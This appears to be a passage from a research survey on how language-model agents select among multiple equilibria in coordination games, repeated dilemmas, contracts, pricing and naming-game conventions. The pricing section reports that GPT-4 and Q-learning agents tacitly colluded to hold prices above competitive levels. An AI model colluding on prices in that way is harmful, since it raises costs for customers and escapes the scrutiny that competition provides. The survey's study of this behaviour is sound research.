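Shuffling the options lowered the matching rate by 10.5 points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, but Qwen3 30B lost 21, and GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, about the level of chance. A test that shows both players the same list may therefore overstate how well a model would coordinate if separate developers wrote the two prompts.

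In another test, the researchers removed the story and showed only a table of payoffs for "Action A" and "Action B". The last column below gives the results for No Conflict, a game in which one action is best for each player whatever the other does.

| Model | Both stag: story → table | Both hare: story → table | Best outcome in No Conflict, table only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% → 90% | 19% → 2% | 100% |
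| GPT-5.2 | 31% → 40% | 42% → 32% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% → 43% | 10% → 29% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% → 22% | 8% → 31% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% → 1% | 9% → 99% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the clearest change of equilibrium. Its two choices formed an equilibrium about as often with the story (89%) as without it (92%), but without the story nearly all of those equilibria were stag. Llama 3.2 3B seems to have switched from stag to hare, but it also chose the wrong action in every No Conflict game, as would a model that picks the same label every time. Llama 3.3 70B passed the No Conflict check, but its choices mismatched in 47% of the stag hunts without the story, so removing the story reduced its coordination more than it shifted the model to the other equilibrium.

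The benchmark also includes a milder change that keeps the story and adds the numbers. Its effect is reported only for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points and the highest-total score fell by 10.6.

### Messages and recommendations

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes by adding a few sentences to the stories. Without any addition, the six models they tested reached the highest total payoff in 62% of stories. The five kinds of addition raised this rate by 3 to 31 percentage points. The smallest gain came from describing a contract that bound the other party, and the largest from describing a trusted mediator who recommended an action.

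The mediator recommended the action that leads to a good joint outcome, so models following advice may account for much of that gain. Two of the other additions, payments and penalties, change the payoffs and therefore the game. Messages and contracts are more informative about selection because they mainly change what each player knows about the other. In a stag hunt, if one player makes a believable promise to hunt stag, the other's best reply is to hunt stag too.

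In Chicken, the same kind of promise raised the crash rate from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Both players read that the other driver would swerve, and models that read this often went straight. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who will swerve, so at least some of these models were using information about the other player in the way that equilibrium theory assumes.

### Assigned roles

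A prompt can also describe the role a model plays. Manoranjan and Gaikwad studied this with their four-agent environmental game, varying whether each agent received a description of its role's motives and whether it saw the payoff table. They ran each combination five times on 53 scenarios. In 41 of these, the green outcome is an equilibrium and the tragedy of the commons is not, and in the other 12 the reverse is true.

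In the 12 tragedy scenarios, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 90% of runs and Qwen-7B in 65% when they saw the payoffs and had no role description. Under the other three conditions, they almost never did. In the green scenarios, showing the payoffs to agents without roles had the opposite effect:

| Model | Equilibrium reached, payoffs hidden | Equilibrium reached, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
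| Qwen-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% |

The paper concludes that role descriptions determine which equilibrium a simulation produces. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because no scenario offers a choice between the two equilibria. In the tragedy scenarios, agents with roles chose green actions 20% to 59% of the time, so most groups ended in a mixture that was not an equilibrium. The role descriptions kept the Qwen models from reaching the tragedy equilibrium but didn't lead them to a different one.

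The pooled figures are also hard to interpret. For Qwen-32B with visible payoffs and no roles, the paper gives the tragedy's share of equilibria as 88.6%, but the run counts imply at most 54 tragedies among about 88 equilibria, or 61%, unless the calculation left some equilibria out. Some of the effect may also come from differences in the instructions. According to the appendix, agents without a role were told to reason about best replies, and agents who saw the payoffs were told to look for a Nash equilibrium.

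The researchers also tried seven versions of the role descriptions while keeping the payoffs fixed. A scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes on average, and sometimes as many as five. This shows that wording affects the outcome within a single game, but the count doesn't distinguish equilibria from other outcomes. To test selection directly, an evaluator could change only the role text in a game where both the green outcome and the tragedy are equilibria.

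### Reports about other agents

When agents act in turn, each can react to what the earlier ones have reported. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some of those reports are false. In its main setting, five copies of one model play a stag hunt that succeeds if at least three choose stag. Agents that choose stag get 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while agents that choose hare always get 2. The experiment covers seven models and games of up to four rounds.

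The simulator secretly selected one to four of the five agents. After a selected agent chose an action, the simulator reversed it, both in the public record and in the count that decided whether the hunt succeeded. It also had the same model write a new justification for the reversed action. The other agents saw only the altered report.

With one agent corrupted, 97% of hunts succeeded, and with four, only 12% did. Much of this fall comes directly from the simulator reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses three of them, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt fails. The researchers therefore also counted the original choices, which would still have met the threshold in 78% of rounds with four agents corrupted. An evaluator who saw only the final results could easily and wrongly conclude that most groups had switched to hare.

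The agents responded to the reports to some extent. They were 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all visible reports were stag than when no stag reports were visible (95% interval 42 to 58). This is a correlation within shared histories, so it doesn't establish how much of the difference the reports caused.

The design also favours stag. The prompt tells each agent to help the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium". The payoffs favour stag too, because a player who gives each of the others a 50% chance of choosing stag expects 2.75 from stag and 2 from hare. Hare becomes the better choice only when that chance falls below about 39%. The high rate of stag choices is therefore weak evidence about what these models would do under a neutral prompt or with a stricter threshold.

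The study had no five-agent runs without corruption, so it is hard to separate a model's reaction to false reports from its general ability to play the game. A simple rule based on the visible reports matched 83% to 85% of choices overall, but only about 62% of those by Llama-3.1-8B. That model may have reacted differently to corruption, or it may just have played less consistently. An experimenter could isolate the effect of information by altering the reports but still carrying out the agents' real choices, a condition left for future work.

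### Price histories

An agent's information can also include results from earlier rounds. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 50 GPT-5 agents decide whether to pay a fixed price, the same for everyone, to join something that becomes more valuable as more of them join. Without other participants, agents value it at between 0 and 49, and each additional participant adds 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the condition. The researchers asked the agents to predict how many would join, and compared the predictions with the equilibrium in which everyone predicts turnout correctly.

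The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted number of participants. Each pair of figures compares the shortest history with the longest. The paper gives the longest history as six rounds in one place and thirteen in another.

| Price history shown | Error, weak network effect | Error, strong network effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Steadily rising | 6.2 → 2.2 | 11.1 → 5.2 |
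| Steadily falling | 9.0 → 2.5 | 17.2 → 5.0 |
| Swinging, then converging | 15.9 → 6.5 | 18.7 → 13.9 |
| Swinging ever more widely | 17.2 → 4.3 | 18.7 → 9.1 |

An agent that always guessed 25 would have an error of 17.1. When the agents saw a short history of swinging prices, their errors were about that large or larger, even though they did much better with no history. A long history of steady prices helped most, perhaps because an agent can extend a trend without working out what the others will do.

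These are large effects of information, but they don't show agents moving between equilibria, because each price has essentially one equilibrium turnout. One more participant adds at most 0.75 to the value of joining, while the next agent in line values joining at 1 less, so growth in turnout can't sustain itself. The histories changed how far the predictions were from that equilibrium.

With a stronger network effect, the same experiment could test equilibrium selection. If each participant added 1.25 to the value of joining for each of the others and the price were 55, nobody joining would be an equilibrium, because even the keenest agent values joining alone at 49. Everyone joining would also be an equilibrium, because the least keen agent would get 61.25 from the other 49. An evaluator could then show some groups a history of high turnout and others a history of low turnout, and see whether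 they settled on different equilibria.

### Scoring against one selected equilibrium

An evaluator can reasonably score agents by their distance from the predicted equilibrium when a game has only one. When it has several, the evaluator must first choose one as the target. *General Social Agents* does this with Harsanyi and Selten's procedure. The score then depends on the selection rule as well as on the agents.

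The stag-hunt results from Cobben and colleagues show how much this can matter:

| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stag | 85% | 70% | 31% |
| All hare | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Either one | 88% | 89% | 73% |

The models' ranking reverses when the target equilibrium changes from stag to hare. If either equilibrium counts, the first two models are practically tied. Stag is payoff-dominant in every story, but hare is risk-dominant in some, so the choice of criterion could determine which model looks closest to theory.

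The same problem affects measures of distance. In the stag hunt where hunting hare always yields 3, an agent that hunts stag 60% of the time is 40 percentage points from always hunting stag, 60 from always hunting hare and 15 from the mixed equilibrium. Matching the agent to the nearest equilibrium would select the mixed one, even though it is unstable.

In pure coordination games, scoring agents by their distance from a selected equilibrium can penalise success. A selection rule that ignores labels cannot distinguish between two otherwise identical options, so it can only select the equilibrium in which both players choose at random with equal odds. Two agents that always pick the first option would be as far from that equilibrium as possible, yet they would match every time if they saw the options in the same order, while agents that played the selected equilibrium would match only half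 the time. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the distance to each equilibrium separately, along with the agents' payoffs.

### Misunderstanding or selection

One might object that these shifts show only that language models misunderstand the games. A model that hunts stag in one story and hare in another would then be reacting to surface features of the text rather than selecting an equilibrium.

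This is probably right for some models. Llama 3.2 3B identified the type of game only 11% of the time, worse than random guessing among six types, but scored 79% on the stag-hunt stories. A habit of cooperating would be enough to explain that score. Qwen-32B missed most green equilibria once it could see the payoffs, which also suggests that it was not working them out reliably.

But misunderstanding can't easily explain the gap between the stronger models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash named the game (96% and 97%) and found its equilibria (87% and 88%) almost equally well, but their stag scores were 31% and 85%. Claude Opus 4.5 moved from hare to stag when the story was removed, but it stayed at an equilibrium about as often as before and made no errors in No Conflict.

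No Conflict is an easy check, though. An agent could pass it, and also hunt stag every time, by picking the action with the largest number in the table. That rule would make it go straight in Chicken, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both swerved in at least 94% of the bare Chicken games, so the model was not following the rule.

The wording may also change the model's objective. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and in none of the versions without a story. The game has only one equilibrium, so equilibrium selection can't explain the change. The stories may have led the model to give weight to both players' results.

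The same motive would make stag more attractive in a stag hunt. When hare always pays 3, a hunter that cares only about its own payoff does better with stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to choose stag. If the hunter wants to maximise the total payoff, stag yields 8 when the partner chooses stag and 3 when the partner chooses hare, while hare yields 3 and 6. The threshold then falls to 37.5%. A story could therefore move a model from hare to stag without changing its expectations about the partner.

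An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking four questions under each wording:

- What would the model do if the partner were certain to hunt stag, and what if the partner were certain to hunt hare? A model that understands the game should answer stag and then hare.
- What does it expect the partner to do? If the wording works by changing expectations, this prediction should move together with the model's own choice.
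- What does it do in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same wording? A change there points to different goals or to confusion.
- What does it do if the evaluator swaps the labels and their order? A choice that follows the label has little to do with the payoffs.

The evidence for equilibrium selection is strongest if the conditional answers are correct under both wordings, play in the Prisoner's Dilemma stays the same, and the prediction and the choice change together. Claude Opus 4.5's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma does change, so its move from hare to stag may reflect a change in goals as well as expectations. GT-HarmBench doesn't report what the models expected their partners to do, which would help most in distinguishing the two.

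## Repeated play, where many outcomes are stable

When two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If they keep playing, each can make its next action depend on what the other has done, and the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. The number of strategies also grows quickly, because a strategy has to specify an action for every history. An agent with two actions has two pure strategies for one round, 32 for two rounds and about two million for three.

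### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the payoffs in each round are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

After every round, there is a probability δ that another round follows. One possible strategy is permanent retaliation, or grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If both players use it, each gets 3 per round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

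3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, for example, a player expects 15 from cooperating and 9 from defecting at the start.

But permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ. If the partner will defect in every round regardless, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. Making the game longer adds the cooperative equilibrium without removing this one.

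Players can also sustain other patterns by threatening to defect forever if anyone departs from them. The table gives examples, with average payoffs per round over a long game.

| Pattern | Smallest δ that sustains it | Average payoffs | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Players take turns defecting alone | 0.25 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate, then only the first defects, and so on | about 0.84 | 4, 1.5 | 0.75 |
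| Both always cooperate | 0.5 | 3, 3 | 1 |

In the third pattern, the second player puts up with being exploited every other round because the alternative is 1 per round forever.

So the game alone does not determine the measured cooperation rate. If one pair of agents cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, the second pair may understand the game just as well but have reached a different equilibrium.

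### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If a game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, almost any division of payoffs can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

To state this precisely, let mᵢ be the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i when i replies as well as possible:

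mᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

A list of payoffs v = (v₁, …, vₙ) is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs from single rounds. Player i's average payoff in the repeated game is (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹uᵢ(aₜ), where aₜ is the combination of actions in round t. Here δ can be a continuation probability or a discount factor, which measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one. The theorem is then:

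*For every feasible v with vᵢ > mᵢ for all players, there is a threshold below 1 such that, whenever δ is above it, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with average payoffs v.*

The players must be able to observe each other's past actions. They also need a shared random signal to reach some average payoffs exactly, but they can get close without one by switching between actions over time.

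A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of the folk theorem for subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, including after someone has defected. This version holds for all two-player games, but with three or more players it needs an extra condition on the feasible payoffs, which makes it possible to reward players for punishing others.

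In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mᵢ is 1 because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Total payoff per round can therefore be anywhere from 2 to 6 in equilibrium if δ is high enough. One player's average can be anything from 1 to just under 4.33, so a ranking of agents by their own payoffs depends heavily on which equilibrium they play.

### When the players know the last round

If both players know which round is last, they defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterward. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same argument works back to the first round. The only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round, even if the game has 1,000 rounds.

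Telling the agents how many rounds they will play gives an evaluator a single outcome only if the agents are sure of each other's payoffs and reasoning. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can return in a long finite game if there is a small chance that a player is "irrational" in some way, such as being committed to retaliation. By varying the kind of irrationality, they recover all the payoffs that the infinite game allows. An AI agent that meets an unfamiliar language model can hardly rule out such a commitment.

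The argument also fails if the one-round game has several equilibria, because players can then threaten to switch to a worse one in later rounds. Take a four-round stag hunt with the usual payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Even a first round in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare can be part of an equilibrium. The stag hunter would gain 3 by switching to hare, but would lose 1 in each of the next three rounds if the partner responded by hunting hare instead of stag. The hare hunter would gain only 1 by switching to stag, and would face the same total loss of 3.

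An evaluator should therefore report what information the prompt gave the agents about the length of the game, as well as how many rounds they played.

### Mechanisms that support cooperation

Repetition is one of several ways to make cooperation stable. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of mechanism on language models:

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with a 0.8 chance of another round each time.
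- Reputation: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, knowing in advance what it will do.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals and voted on them. The researchers tested six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They paired all six with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives work against the group. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

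| Mechanism | Average score | After simulated competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The order of the top three is less certain than it looks in the table, because the reported uncertainty for repetition is 0.14. But all the mechanisms did better than no mechanism, and the gap between contracts and reputation is large.

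These mechanisms add cooperative equilibria, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. They prove that cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium under every mechanism in the table except the simpler reputation system, for which they have a weaker result. The list of equilibria therefore can't explain why scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. The reputation system with the stronger theoretical guarantee even scored slightly lower than the simpler one.

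Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium even when players can agree to a contract that discourages it. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a player who defects alone must pay the cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating against a defector yields 2.5, more than the 1 from defecting, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does. But if the contract takes effect only when both players accept it, a player who expects the other to refuse gains nothing by accepting, so refusing and defecting is still an equilibrium. A designer could remove that equilibrium by imposing the contract. Some contract designs in earlier research also rule out inefficient outcomes, although they can divide the gains very unequally.

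Some of the lost cooperation has causes other than equilibrium selection. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen, and GPT-4o's average under mediation was only 0.24, while Claude and both Gemini set-ups scored above 0.85. The simulated competition reduces the influence of weaker models by making the more successful ones more common over 1,000 steps. But it always started from equal shares of the six set-ups, so the scores near 1 don't show that a population starting mostly with defectors would also reach cooperation.

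Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that it made little difference under repetition. Their version of the game has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. They tested only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Cooperation is an equilibrium at all three values, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore the future. A test at 0.3 would be more informative, because mutual cooperation in every round is not an equilibrium at that value. The reputation results are harder to reconcile with theory, since cooperation tended to rise when future rounds became less likely.

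### The same donor game with different endings

Each combination in CoopEval had only three repeats, too few to show how much identical runs differ. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an older experiment, gives a clearer example. Groups of 12 agents play a donor game in which each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair can give some of its units to the other, who receives twice that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, but donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round and some of what earlier partners gave.

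After 12 rounds, the half of the group with the most units survives. New agents replace the rest and write their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. This repeats for ten generations. Agents end a generation with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything. Nobody giving is an equilibrium, because an agent that gives alone loses units and gets nothing back.

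The researchers ran the experiment five times for each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs and did not develop in the other two. GPT-4o's results declined slightly in all five. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved for a few generations and then collapsed. Claude's average rises over the generations, but it doesn't describe either the successful runs or the failed ones.

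The Claude runs that succeeded began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the runs that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group whose initial generosity falls below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. That threshold would be the boundary between two basins of attraction. But if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would still be the two least generous runs one time in ten by chance. A better test would assign groups different starting donations, say 40% and 60%, and compare how they end.

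Giving agents the option to pay to reduce a recipient's units led to more successful Claude runs, though the runs still varied widely. Gemini agents overused the option and ended up poorer.

All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. In CoopEval's reputation tests, the closest recent comparison, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

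### Pricing agents

Companies that sell competing products also play a repeated game. A company can win customers by undercutting its rival, but the rival may cut its prices in response. The competitive price is the one at which neither company could gain in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both companies would charge. The folk theorem implies that patient companies can sustain many prices, including the competitive one.

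Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated this with Q-learning agents. The agents could not communicate and had no instruction to collude, but they consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually somewhat below the monopoly price. When one agent cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The agents' behavior typically took hundreds of thousands of repetitions to stabilize, and no theorem guarantees that such learners will reach an equilibrium.

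High prices alone don't prove that agents have reached a collusive equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier simulations in which learners with no memory of past actions kept output low, which raises prices. Without memory, these learners couldn't punish a rival for undercutting, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first typically led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly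 price. Agents given the first prompt earned total profits close to the highest possible.

The agents' knowledge of demand probably doesn't explain this difference. Agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more. They also expressed more concern about price wars in their written plans. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than in the original run.

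The original data come from late 2023 and early 2024, but in the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2. The prompt therefore seems to matter for a newer model too, although the size of the effect could differ.

The agents' responses to each other's price changes fit a pattern of reward and punishment. An evaluator could test for equilibrium directly by resetting a finished run, making one agent cut its price, and tracking that agent's profit over the remaining periods. If any such cut raises the agent's total profit, the pair was not in equilibrium.

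### Whether simple strategies narrow the range

One could reply that the folk theorem makes the problem look worse than it is. It allows extremely complicated strategies, but real agents may use only a few simple ones, in which case most of the theoretical equilibria would never occur.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered language-model agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models tended not to defect first, to retaliate against defection and to forgive it, as successful classical strategies commonly do. If all agents behaved this way, most pairs would cooperate.

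But a small set of strategies can still support a wide range of results. Suppose agents use only permanent retaliation and permanent defection. With δ = 0.8 and the payoffs above, their expected totals are:

| | Partner retaliates permanently | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate permanently | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| Always defect | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt, like the one Skyrms derived from repeated play. It has one equilibrium where both agents retaliate and another where both defect, so the cooperation rate still ranges from 0 to 1.

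Simple strategies do make the outcome easier to predict. In this table, retaliation is the better choice if the chance that the partner will also use it is above one in seven. At δ = 0.6, the chance must be above one half. When δ is above 0.6, cooperation is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. An evaluator who knows that agents use only these two strategies has good reason to expect cooperation in a long game, unless the agents start out very pessimistic about each other.

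However, language models don't all use the same simple strategies. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after the other player defected once, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving. In two of CoopEval's four games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even though they would meet the same partners again.

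These differences matter most when agents make mistakes. If two permanent retaliators each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, they have about a 13% chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. Two forgiving agents would recover from most such mistakes. Both pairs would look the same in a short test without errors.

An evaluator can identify an agent's strategies by pairing it with fixed opponents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 of these, including one that always defects and one that copies the other player's last action. Every model faces the same opponents, so the results don't depend on how a partner adapts. The evaluator can then use the observed strategies to predict how two agents will play together. To check the prediction, the evaluator can run that pair several times, with an accidental defection in some runs.

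## How groups of agents form and abandon conventions

Two agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. In a large group, an agent may not meet the same partner again for a long time, and no encounter involves everyone. The group can still arrive at a shared convention through many separate meetings. Researchers use the naming game, in which agents try to say the same word as whoever they meet, to study how this happens.

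### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Each encounter has five steps:

1. The simulator picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the list of allowed names in a random order, and a record of its own last few encounters.
3. Both choose a name at the same time.
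4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the encounter to its memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It doesn't mention a group or changing partners, and nobody earns anything for group-wide agreement.

Everyone using the same name is an equilibrium, so ten names give ten equilibria, all with the same payoffs and rate of matching. The choice of name matters when the names stand for something, such as file formats that other systems may not accept or words that carry a stereotype.

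In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last five encounters. Agents that choose at random match 10% of the time and lose an average of 35 points per encounter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on one letter by about round 15, while groups of Llama 2 agents, the oldest of the four models, took longer. A round is a batch of pairings that grows with the size of the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

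De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* that agreement can depend on the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. In their version of the game, one agent proposes a word and the other answers yes or no. Groups of 150 Llama 3.1 8B agents took longer to agree at high temperatures, while Phi-3 14B groups took longer at low ones. At the lowest temperature, the Phi-3 groups still hadn't agreed after 175,000 encounters, but at the highest, agents were down to about one word each after roughly 10,000. A test that stopped at 20,000 encounters could therefore record agreement or disagreement depending on the temperature, which is not part of the game.

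### Group preferences that single agents lack

In the experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, groups settled on some letters much more often than others, though they should settle on each about equally often if the letters are interchangeable. This is partly because some models prefer certain letters from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly began with A, and their groups always settled on it. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents still favoured some letters in the main experiment, even though the agents showed no measurable preference among the ten available.

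In the clearest case, the agents chose between only two names, Q and M. The researchers asked each of the four models for a first choice 5,000 or 10,000 times, and no model's answers differed significantly from an even split. With 10,000 answers, a preference of more than about one percentage point would probably have shown up. Yet groups of every model settled on one of the two names more often than the other.

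To find out where this came from, the researchers measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after different histories. The table compares pairs of histories that are identical except that Q and M change places. Each figure is the probability that the agent uses the name its latest partner used.

| What the agent remembers | Latest partner used M | Latest partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 0.951 | 0.995 |
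| One match | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| A mismatch, then a match | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| A match, then a mismatch | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Two matches | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Two mismatches, with a switch in between | 0.848 | 0.451 |

An agent that cared only about the payoffs would have the same probabilities in both columns. The columns differ most in the last row, where an agent that has failed twice moves to its partner's name 85% of the time if that name is M, but only 45% of the time if it is Q. If all the two-encounter histories are equally common, the overall chance of choosing M is 0.508 in the first encounter, 0.487 in the second and 0.563 in the third. Agents that have failed twice account for almost four-fifths of the third encounter's excess over one half.

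These histories matter more than you would expect from how few there are. If every agent repeated a name that matched and otherwise switched to its partner's name, two mismatched agents would just swap names. The number of agents using each name would never change, and the group would never agree. A group can move toward agreement only when one agent in a mismatched pair switches and the other doesn't. Llama 3.1 agents switch more readily from Q to M than from M to Q, so M gains users. As M spreads, the agents still using Q fail to match more often and get more chances to switch.

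Asking a single agent for its first choice won't reveal a preference that depends on past encounters, because the agent has no history yet. An evaluator can find this preference without running a group of live models. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different histories, including those with fewer than five encounters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured a model's choice probabilities for every history, then used the stored probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched the results from groups of live models.

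The experiment covered four models and eleven pairs of words that carry social stereotypes, with 1,000 simulated runs of 24 agents for each combination. Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed a few, and created preferences where there had been none. The four models' first choices between "her" and "his" were nearly identical, so an audit of those choices would have found almost no difference between the models. Yet groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents favoured "his".

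### Whether the agents were repeating their training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions had emerged spontaneously. One of their objections was that the experiment's code contained a rule from the standard naming game, in which two agents that match discard all their other words. It would therefore be unremarkable for an agent to repeat a successful name.

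In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule as a standard part of the game. They say the real puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to agree with each other. Later evidence suggests groups don't need the rule to move towards agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), agents could choose any of ten letters in every encounter, and the number of letters in use still fell quickly.

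The other objection is data leakage, meaning that a model's training data may have included the test or research about it. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game reminded them of, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful name, though fewer could predict the final outcome. The agents might therefore be following what they had read about such games, and someone who watched only their choices couldn't tell whether they were.

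The reply points out that the models took the prompt to describe a game against a single opponent. Every model gave that answer every time the researchers asked directly. An agent that locked in its first successful name, as the models advised, would hinder group-wide agreement, because different pairs start with different names. The reply also argues that leakage can't explain the group preferences, which differ from model to model.

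Only that last argument bears on equilibrium selection. What a model has read about coordination games could explain why its copies coordinate at all, but it is hard to see how it would explain why they settle on M rather than Q. Other habits from training may well explain that choice, but an evaluator still has to measure them.

The dispute matters more for predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If agents coordinate only because they recognise the game, they may fail when the same problem appears in a form they don't recognise, such as two programs choosing a data format. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, but acknowledge that it would be hard to invent one that is also worth studying.

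### Group size

A small group can settle on either name by luck, because the first few matches give one of them a lead. In a larger group, early accidents tend to cancel out, and a slight preference for one name has more effect. As a rough illustration, if each agent in a simple majority vote independently votes for M with probability 0.563, M wins about 74% of the time among 25 agents and more than 99.9% of the time among 1,001.

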